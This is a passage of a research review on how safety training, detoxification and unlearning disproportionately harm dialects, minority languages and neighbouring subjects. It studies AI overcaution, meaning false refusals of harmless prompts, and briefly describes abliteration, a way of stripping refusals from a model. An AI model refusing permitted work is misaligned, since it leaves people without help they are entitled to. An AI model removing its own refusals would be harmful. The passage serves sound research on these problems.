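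A repair called contrastive refinement provides a stronger test. If the coupling causes false refusals, loosening it before safety training should prevent them. Lu and colleagues trained the earlier layers of each model to separate its representations of 250 harmless XSTest prompts from those of 500 harmful prompts, emphasizing the pairs that were hardest to distinguish. They then applied ordinary safety fine-tuning.

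The measured coupling fell, and so did false refusals. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of harmless prompts instead of 34%, and Llama-3-8B answered 85% instead of 59%. The extra prompts alone can't account for this, because just adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen only to 53% and left Llama at 59%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell slightly, from 95% to 94% for Qwen and from 93% to 91% for Llama. Llama also lost 6 points on a set of science questions, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinary fine-tuned version only 46% of the time.

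Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they retested contrastive refinement on three older chat models. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, including harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. Contrastive refinement did worse in eight of 15 comparisons of false refusals and scored 2 to 7 points lower on JailbreakBench, a safety test. However, they were promoting a rival method, and their models had already been through safety training, which may make harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes harder to separate.

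The paper's method takes each training update from a harmless example that resembles a harmful one and removes the part that lies along the main directions of the harmful updates. With this step alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 72% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 66%, and adding a contrastive step raised the share to 77%. Safety scores stayed within about a point of those for ordinary fine-tuning. The result supports the theory only indirectly, because the method leaves the updates from the harmful examples in place.

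Both teams reported results by benchmark, not by topic, dialect or language. Lu and colleagues measured coupling only between broad types of prompt, so it is still a guess that a dialect or the name of a minority group is tightly coupled to harmful prompts. The theory also starts from a similarity already in the pretrained model and doesn't explain where it came from. Associations in the pretraining text, like the one between "gay" and insults on Wikipedia, are a plausible source.

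### Stock phrases as a shortcut

Refusals in training data tend to open with the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *Refuse without Refusal* tests whether this repetition teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. The researchers split each refusal into a statement that declines and a rationale that explains the danger. They then trained copies of the same pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, changing only how the answers to the harmful prompts were written. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

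| Answers to harmful training prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless OKTest prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

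Removing the refusal statement cut the share of XSTest prompts that the model failed to answer from 61% to 29% for Llama and from 51% to 25% for Mistral-7B. It also slightly raised the rate of harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On four sets of harmful prompts that included attempts to trick the model, the average rate of harmful answers hardly changed.

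The polite greeting contains no refusal or safety language, yet it did nearly as much damage as the refusal statement. That suggests the fixed opening itself is a large part of the problem. Using 15 different refusal statements reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the answer raised the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 60%.

They also ran the only one of these repair experiments that reported results by topic. Their harmful training prompts each contained one of five words (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot), with about 51 prompts per word. They trained five models, each on data where only the answers for one of the words began with a refusal statement. The model trained with refusal statements for "shoot" answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, while the other four answered 88% to 90%. For every word,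 the model trained with refusal statements for it answered the fewest harmless prompts containing it. Developers could therefore make a model answer fewer harmless prompts on one topic just by how they word the refusals in its training data.

The size of the effect is less certain, because there were only 50 test prompts per word. For "kill", the drop relative to the model trained on rationales alone was three prompts. The damage also spread somewhat beyond the chosen word. The share of harmless prompts about money that were answered fell from 60% to 42% even in the four models whose refusal statements concerned other words.

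Stock phrases can't be the whole cause, since Llama trained without them still failed to answer 29% of the XSTest prompts. These experiments also used small safety data sets and no reinforcement learning, whereas developers of current models use preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The shortcut could hurt speakers of a dialect only if features of that dialect were common in the prompts the model had learned to refuse, and the researchers didn't test whether they were.

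### No examples from the slice

Training lowers the total error on the examples it includes. If none of them covers a particular topic or group of speakers, the model can get worse there without increasing the training loss, so training does not correct the decline. Dixon and colleagues similarly argued that with too little data on an identity term, a classifier has "no error signal" to make it distinguish an insult from a neutral mention.

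Reclaimed slurs are a good example. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss an earlier test in which four hate-speech detectors handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues think the detectors had seen many friendly uses of profanity in training but few of slurs.

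If missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Dixon and colleagues did reduce the differences between identity terms by adding harmless passages, but results for chat models are mixed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on 500 examples, of which 100 were harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. The share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 26% to 66%. Its score on OKTest, which had supplied none of the training prompts, rose from 76% to 92%. One of its two safety scores fell by 2 points and the other didn't change. But the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Gemma-7B-it answered fell from 62% to 58%. The other 400 examples were ordinary requests and harmful ones, so the 100 lookalikes may not explain all of these changes.

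Missing data explains why a loss goes uncorrected, but something else has to cause the loss, such as refusal spreading from similar prompts. A slice with no training examples could just as easily improve through what the model learns elsewhere. In some cases the effect of missing data is hard to separate from the cause of the loss, as with the missing Bengali data that the next section describes.

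Sabadin and colleagues also argue that a shortage of data can't be the only cause, because the best-documented dialect penalty concerns a variety of English, the language with the most training data. More capable systems don't necessarily close the gap. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open moderation systems separated harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in eleven languages. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

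### A deliberate margin around dangerous topics

Some losses are no accident. A developer often can't tell a legitimate researcher from someone planning an attack, because both may send the same question. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the people asking it mean harm, that answering one of them costs $H$, and that refusing a legitimate user costs $B$. Refusing everyone is the cheaper policy whenever

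$$pH > (1 - p)B$$

If a developer considers a harmful answer 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, it should refuse a question when more than about one in 10,000 of the people asking it are malicious. If ten in 10,000 are malicious, the other 9,990 are refused too. This reasoning fits the concentration of losses in biology and computer security, where the worst outcomes are severe, and it accounts for choices such as Anthropic's wide filter on Fable 5. But it can't explain a penalty for using a dialect, because no developer has a safety reason to impose one.

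The calculation assumes that the model must either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this choice is what forces developers into rules as broad as "never answer virology requests". Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

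$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a response's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. With invented numbers, full instructions for something dangerous might score $1 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The model therefore learns to help as far as the safety policy allows. In effect, the developer can apply the safety margin to particular details instead of the whole topic.

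Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, meant to differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer, and answers to benign and dual-use prompts slightly more helpful. On 620 biology prompts, it raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale, with no loss of safety. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. The only reported loss of safety was a small increase in unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity.

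None of these figures is a false refusal rate. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a point, was on malicious prompts, where refusing was usually right and a refusal with safety advice scored higher than a bare one. Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over answers that a grader judged safe, so the averages for the two versions may cover different prompts. The new training also changed how the model words its refusals, so some of the improvement could come from weakening the stock-phrase shortcut.

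The method can also make a model less useful to a legitimate user. Yuan and colleagues asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says of a similar question that the user might be preparing a July 4th display or a school project, or might be building explosives. The older o3, trained to refuse unsafe requests, gave full specifications, but refused when the same request sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even when the wording was neutral and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets instead, so a licensed technician using that wording would have got more from o3. Yuan and colleagues reported results by apparent intent and by four categories of harm, with biology as a separate case, but not by profession, dialect or language.

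## Before-and-after experiments on dialects, identity terms and languages

Biased labels, shared weights and missing examples are all reasons to expect that safety interventions harm some groups more than others. A before-and-after experiment can check whether they do, provided that it covers at least two groups. Let $s_k$ be the score on the slice in question and $s_r$ the score on a reference slice, such as standard English. The extra effect on the slice is

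$$E_k = (s_k^{\text{after}} - s_k^{\text{before}}) - (s_r^{\text{after}} - s_r^{\text{before}})$$

Before-and-after experiments give the strongest evidence of cause because subtracting the before scores from the after scores removes any gap that existed before the intervention. The after scores alone can't separate that earlier gap from the intervention's effect.

$E_k$ can still have the same value for a caused loss and a widened gap, as in the first section's invented example, where it is −6 for both. A useful experiment therefore reports both bracketed terms as well as their difference.

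Two other conditions are harder to meet. The versions should differ only in the safety intervention, and the score should be equally sensitive to losses in every group. Every experiment in this section falls short on at least one.

### Detoxified text generators

Before chatbots were common, a major safety worry was that text generators would produce insults and slurs. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of preventing this in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model that continues a text instead of answering questions.

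- Domain-adaptive pretraining trains the model further on nontoxic text.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal states and adjusts those states during writing, so that the text becomes less toxic by the classifier's standard.
- GeDi combines the model's token probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained on nontoxic data.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

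Only domain-adaptive pretraining changes GPT-2's own weights. All four methods used the same training data, online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, so they could all inherit the labelling errors described in the previous section.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

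If a model gave each actual next token in a text a probability of 1/20, its perplexity on that text would be 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity on one group's writing means the model now predicts that writing worse.

Xu and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity with and without PPLM on three sets of tweets: nontoxic tweets in white-aligned English, African American English equivalents of those tweets, and 1,000 nontoxic tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets with identity terms. Each factor compares perplexity on the same tweets, so the difference can't come from one set having been harder to begin with.

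Plain GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400.

That figure is hard to translate into harm to a user, because a system can write passable text while giving almost no probability to text that somebody else wrote. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of each token's probability, so a few tokens with a probability near zero can raise it enormously. GeDi's inventors had proposed a default strength of 30 for actual use, but perplexity at that strength was almost infinite, and Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison.

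### What perplexity can miss

Perplexity can also hide a serious loss. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, show this for output filters. Suppose that a filter accepts a text $x$ with probability $a(x)$, which is never below some small number $\epsilon$, and that the model keeps writing until the filter accepts something. The probability that the filtered system produces $x$ is

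$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)\,a(x)}{A}$$

where $A$ is the filter's average acceptance rate. Since $A$ is at most 1 and $a(x)$ is at least $\epsilon$, $Q(x)$ is at least $\epsilon P(x)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the length of the text gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log Q(x) \le -\frac{1}{n}\log P(x) - \frac{1}{n}\log \epsilon$$

For a text of 100 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5%. A filter could reject 99% of all texts that mention female actors and barely affect perplexity. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

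Human ratings avoid both problems. Xu and colleagues had each system continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. They rated all four methods less toxic than GPT-2. But more than 80% of crowdworkers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt, and every method except domain-adaptive pretraining scored worse on fluency.

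Annotators gave even lower quality ratings for prompts in African American English, and relevance ratings fell the most. They preferred GeDi to GPT-2 on relevance half as often for these prompts as for white-aligned ones. In one example, GeDi continued a white-aligned prompt with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and its African American English equivalent with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample was small, at fifty prompts per dialect, but the ratings show a difference in the same direction as the perplexity results.

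Part of the damage may come from a mismatch between training and test data. Xu and colleagues trained the detoxification methods on online comments but tested them on tweets, and they attribute some of the overall rise in perplexity to this. The mismatch affected both dialects, but it may have been greater for African American English if the comments contained little of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detoxification did more damage to this dialect, but weaker evidence that biased labels were the reason. Testing that explanation would require a second run with corrected labels.

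### Filtering the training text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind intervened earlier, by filtering the training data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, then trained new copies without the pages that an automatic scorer rated as toxic. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. The researchers measured the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

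Filtering raised the loss for every group tested, but most for marginalized groups, including some that the original model had not disadvantaged. The original model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 compared with 3.412), while the filtered models did worse on text about the women. Text about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than text about European Americans (3.46 compared with 3.68) but had the largest increase of any ethnic group. For African American English, filtering widened an existing gap, as the original model's loss was already 5.53, compared with 4.77 for white-aligned English.

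The strictest filter also removed 78% of the training pages, and even random removal of that much text might hurt the model most on rarer kinds of writing. It is also unclear how much readers would notice, because human ratings of comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt differed from those for the original model by at most 4%.

### Tuning that helps everyone unequally

Ryan and colleagues tested chat models, but they studied alignment in general, not safety training alone. The training data taught the models to follow ordinary instructions as well as to be harmless. The researchers compared nine 7-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training: the pretrained models Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven fine-tuned or preference-tuned versions of them.

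To compare dialects, Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of US, Indian or Nigerian English. One player describes a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the correct guess and asked each model for the secret word.

The pretrained Llama 2 model was right only about 5% of the time and the pretrained Mistral model about 8%, with little difference between dialects. Fine-tuning the Mistral models raised accuracy on every dialect, but most on US English. The table gives the gains in percentage points, along with those for Yi, a Chinese model that Ryan and colleagues tested as a check.

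| Training step | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| Mistral to OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |
| Yi-6B to Yi-6B-Chat | +4.0 | +2.4 | +7.4 |

Across the main models, the accuracy gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point before alignment to as much as 17.1 points after it. This is a wider gap, not a loss of accuracy caused by alignment. Most of the gap opened during supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning changed accuracy much less, although it gave US English a further significant gain in one model, Zephyr.

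The small initial gap may be misleading, because a model that gets only 8% of the answers right has little room to do worse on any dialect. Mistral may already have understood US English better, but this may not have shown in its scores until fine-tuning taught it the task. The transcripts also record different conversations, so some sets may have been harder than others. In Yi, Indian English gained most, so the advantage for US English is not universal.

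One of their checks shows that a test can easily produce a false loss. Qwen, another Chinese model, seemed to become less accurate after alignment. Its chat version had started explaining its guesses and was reaching the limit of ten tokens per answer. With a limit of 100 tokens and the model's own chat format, its accuracy improved after alignment, as it did for the other models.

Ryan and colleagues also describe a case in which a chat model, Starling, did not pick up its reward model's bias. The reward model ranked countries much as American adults do, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with a 2023 Gallup poll. Starling's own preferences, measured by perplexity, stayed close to those of the other Mistral-based models, probably because the tuning prompts did not cover questions of this kind. A dialect bias that affects every prompt could therefore still transfer.

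### The fall in Bengali

In the same study, alignment reduced performance in one language but improved it in most others. Ryan and colleagues gave the models two tests in nine languages. In one, the models had to extract the answer to a question from a paragraph, and the other was multiple-choice reading comprehension.

All four finished chat models got worse on the extraction test in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu 2 and 0.8% for Starling. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most of the other languages, so an average over all nine languages would have hidden their decline in Bengali. Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

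Ryan and colleagues traced the difference to the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers had meant to train it on English, but 13.1% of its examples were in other languages, which probably accounts for much of its improvement. Only 71 examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's data were 99.9% English and contained no Bengali.

A shortage of Bengali examples can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu improved on the multiple-choice test in all nine languages, including Bengali, after training on the same 71 examples. Fine-tuning may have damaged an ability that only the extraction test required, such as copying a short answer exactly in Bengali script, but this is a guess. Ryan and colleagues used models that other developers had released, so they couldn't test whether adding Bengali examples would remove the loss. They also couldn't tell how much of the loss came from safety data.

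### Refusal training in twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, come closer to isolating safety training. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered so that they rarely refused. The method, called abliteration, finds the average difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, then removes the direction of that difference from the model's computations.

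They then trained refusal back in using direct preference optimization. Each training example paired a harmful prompt with two answers, and the preferred answer was always a refusal. The data contained no harmless requests, which makes it easier to attribute any changes to the refusal examples, but developers normally mix such examples with ordinary ones to limit the damage.

Krasnodębska and colleagues used prompts in twelve European languages. They classed six as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). They trained on four mixes: all twelve languages equally, only the high-resource languages, only English, and every language except English.

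To measure ordinary usefulness, they wrote 50 harmless prompts per language, asking the model to rephrase a text, give an opinion or write a polite request. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and, separately, for correctness, meaning how well the answer did what the prompt asked. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Refusal training data | Training examples | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Correctness, high-resource | Correctness, low-resource |
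|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.9% | 4.53 | 4.15 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 0.5% | 4.32 | 3.31 |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.9% | 3.95 | 3.55 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.0% | 4.17 | 3.71 |

Training on the mix of all twelve languages made the model safest, but it lowered correctness by 0.84 points in the low-resource languages, compared with 0.21 in the high-resource ones. With the other two mixes in the table, the two groups lost similar amounts. The gap therefore depended on the training mix, and it was widest in a mix that included the low-resource languages.

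The table leaves out the English-only mix because its correctness scores for German, Italian, Spanish and Polish are identical to its fluency scores, which suggests a copying error. The smaller model's published scores for the low-resource languages have the same problem. All six correctness scores for its starting version match the fluency scores, so they can't be used to compare correctness before and after training.

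The low-resource average also hides large differences between languages. After training on all twelve languages, correctness fell by 1.46 points in Latvian, 1.28 in Lithuanian and 1.06 in Slovenian. In Polish it fell by 0.30, about the same as in English (0.32) and less than in Spanish (0.52). If scores vary by about one point from prompt to prompt, the 95% interval for a change in one language is roughly ±0.4. The three largest falls are well outside that range, while those in Polish and English are within it.

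Fluency rose in both groups as correctness fell. Well-written refusals of harmless requests would produce this pattern, and the training examples were all refusals. But the scores don't show whether the model refused or misunderstood the task, and a model did all the scoring.

Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that multilingual training can improve safety without degrading general performance. They base this on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After training on all twelve languages, the large model's score fell from 76.4 to 76.2 in the high-resource languages and from 68.5 to 68.2 in the three low-resource languages the test covers. As the section on averages explained, a multiple-choice score can stay flat while the quality of written answers drops. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which trained models in four languages and tested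 their safety in ten, also reports that the models retained their knowledge and reasoning ability. That favours its method, but such tests could miss the kind of loss that appeared in Latvian.

After English-only refusal training, the share of the smaller model's replies that were in the language of the prompt also fell, from 88% to 45% for German and from 74% to 23% for Slovak. The larger model stayed close to 100%. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured this alongside safety, so many of the replies in the wrong language were probably refusals that the model had learned to give in English. For the smaller model in low-resource languages, translating the prompt into English and the answer back gave better results than asking directly.

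### Larger chat models with their refusals removed

It is still unknown whether the 2021 dialect results hold for modern chat models. The closest later test, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), concerns languages. It compares four chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with their abliterated versions and leaves dialects such as African American English to future work.

Using an abliterated model as the "before" version is a compromise, because companies don't publish versions trained to be helpful without any safety data. Abliteration needs no new training data, so it doesn't introduce a new mix of languages, but it may remove more than the refusals.

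Yoon and colleagues took prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, which sound risky but are harmless, and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A judge model compared the two versions' answers for helpfulness. They define the safety cost in a language as the abliterated version's win rate, with ties counting as half a win, and then subtract the cost in English:

$$\text{extra cost}_L = \text{cost}_L - \text{cost}_{\text{English}}$$

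Averaged over the five languages, the harm was 19.3 points greater than for English speakers with Gemma 3 and 10.9 points greater with Qwen2.5. It was about the same with Llama 3.3 (0.6 points greater) and 10.3 points smaller with Qwen3.

The name "cost" is confusing, because a cost of 50% means that the two versions are equally helpful, and anything lower means that the judge usually preferred the model with its safety training intact. For Gemma 3, the cost was about 18% in English and 37% in the other languages. Overall, the judge preferred the safety-trained version in every language, but by a smaller margin outside English. The abliterated version came out ahead only on the hard part of OR-Bench, and then only narrowly and in some languages, such as Vietnamese (54%) and Arabic (53%).

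The gap appeared mostly on prompts that sound risky. On ordinary requests, it shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. The safety-trained and abliterated versions scored almost the same on multiple-choice and similar benchmarks in every language. Refusals explained most of the gap on risky-sounding prompts, but on ordinary requests the safety-trained models gave less useful answers without refusing more often. Some of the gap reflects the judge's preference for longer answers. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, it fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

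Yoon and colleagues also ran one experiment without abliteration. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 ordinary examples, spread evenly over six languages. One copy then received 20,000 more ordinary examples in those languages, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. Contrary to their headline result, the safety data did the most harm in English. The judge preferred the copy without safety data in 58% of English comparisons, but in only 42% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The theory of shared weights would predict this if prompts in the same language are more tightly coupled.

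This result agrees with the negative figure for the larger Qwen3 model, and Yoon and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that abliteration didn't distort their measurements. They attribute both results to Qwen3's safety training engaging less outside English. Yet the larger model's rate of unsafe answers was 6.7% in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, so any such weakness was slight. Their small experiment is also slightly confounded, because the two copies differed in how much non-English text they saw as well as in whether they saw safety data.

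### How far these results reach today

The studies by Xu, Ryan and Krasnodębska and their colleagues give good reason to think that safety or alignment training affects groups differently, but they don't show that minority groups always fare worse. Detoxifying GPT-2 damaged African American English most. Fine-tuning Mistral helped every dialect but helped US English most, and refusal training in Llama 3.1 hurt Latvian badly while leaving Polish no worse off than English.

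The models are also old or small. GPT-2 medium has about 350 million parameters and can't hold a conversation. Ryan and colleagues' main models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024. Larger size seems to help with at least one of the harms, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama kept answering in the right language when the smaller one did not. But it doesn't prevent all of them, because the large drops in correctness in Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian occurred in the 70-billion-parameter model.

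## Before-and-after experiments on removing dangerous knowledge and on reasoning

Before-and-after experiments can compare a model's knowledge of different subjects as well as its treatment of different groups of speakers. Some of the clearest evidence of local harm comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model's weights, rather than teach the model to refuse requests. When unlearning targets dangerous facts, it may also remove related harmless ones.

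Researchers use one collection of text, the forget set, to represent the knowledge to remove and another, the retain set, to represent what should remain. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the goal strictly, requiring the model to behave as closely as possible to how it did before on any input outside the forget set and its paraphrases. By that standard, a model that forgets how to make a virus more dangerous should still know ordinary virology. Researchers test this by giving the model a retain test before and after the removal.

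### How RMU removes knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The test, WMDP, has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related knowledge. The knowledge targeted for removal is therefore broader than the dangerous knowledge.

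The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose one fairly early layer, and draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 that stays fixed throughout. They then feed the model text from the forget set and lower this loss:

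$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text of $n_x$ tokens, and $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the activation of the model being trained at token $t$. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector (6.5 for the smallest model and 300 for the two larger ones). The loss falls as the activations on hazardous text approach the same long, meaningless vector, whatever the text is about. Later layers can't extract useful information from such activations. In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues steered the activations in a chosen direction, but they found that the effect depended on the activations' size, not their direction.

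A second loss protects everything else by keeping the activations on the retain set close to those of the frozen copy, $M_{\text{old}}$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training lowers $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the protective term $L_{\text{retain}}$. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and alternates between biosecurity and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

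The forget set contained the biology papers used to write the WMDP questions and passages about hacking from GitHub. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of general text. Li and colleagues had also gathered general biology papers and programming texts to retain, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, since training on similar text could restore the removed knowledge. The training therefore did little to penalise the loss of ordinary virology. Even including the general biology papers would not have fully protected it, because the researchers had excluded any that matched keywords from the biosecurity questions.

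### Damage to neighbouring subjects

For the retain test, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after RMU, where guessing would give 25%:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
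| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 1 or 2 points, but two of the three models did no better than guessing on virology afterwards. Accuracy fell 14 to 30 points more on virology than on college biology, and 19 to 32 points more on computer security than on college computer science.

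This comparison isolates the intervention's effect better than the dialect and language studies do, because the two versions of each model differ only in the unlearning. Sampling noise can't explain the large falls. Even if the computer security test had only 100 questions, the 95% interval around Zephyr's 20-point fall would be about ±14 points. Changes of a few points, like those in college computer science, could be due to chance. Multiple-choice scores can miss refusals, but they do reflect lost knowledge, because a model that has lost a fact has to guess.

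This damage may not all be accidental. Li and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much" because it removes introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. But they point out that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attackers and defenders, so removing what helps attackers inevitably removes some of what helps defenders. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved security professionals and virologists use the original.

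In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge that isn't dangerous. They trained Zephyr to forget law textbooks, then tested it on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 27.8% on the removed law subjects and from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence, a larger drop than on the target. The drop in a neighbouring subject isn't always this large. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics by 5.4.

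A user who asks about a removed subject may not get a clear refusal. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make six models forget facts about invented authors. A judge model then rated the answers to questions about those authors for fluency, relevance and accuracy. The original models scored between 5.0 and 6.3, and the RMU versions between 0.1 and 1.3. The researchers' method scored at least 8.6. It detects when the model no longer has a confident answer and substitutes a refusal. If RMU has the same effect on virology, a student who asks a harmless question might get gibberish.

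### How little a pooled score moves

*Distinguishable Deletion* also tested methods on WMDP and measured what the models retained only by overall MMLU accuracy. Pan and Wang (2026) did the same in *ICCU*, explaining that they pooled the roughly 14,000 questions from all 57 subjects to detect "collateral damage".

An average-sized subject has about 246 questions and a weight of 1/57, or 1.75%. A fall of 26.5 points in such a subject, like Zephyr's in virology, lowers the pooled score by

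$$\frac{26.5}{57} \approx 0.46 \text{ points}$$

If a model went from a perfect score in the subject to guessing, the pooled score would drop by only 75/57, or 1.3 points. If the subject had only 100 questions, the drop would be about 0.5 points. The MMLU scores of the unlearned models in *Distinguishable Deletion* have margins of ±2.2 to ±2.7 points, so the drop from losing a subject completely could fall within them.

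Larger drops in average accuracy are also ambiguous, and a researcher would respond very differently depending on how the losses are spread across subjects. The best method in *Distinguishable Deletion* lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 52.6%. Accuracy might have fallen by 5.9 points in all 57 subjects, or by about 34 points in ten average-sized subjects and not at all in the other 47.

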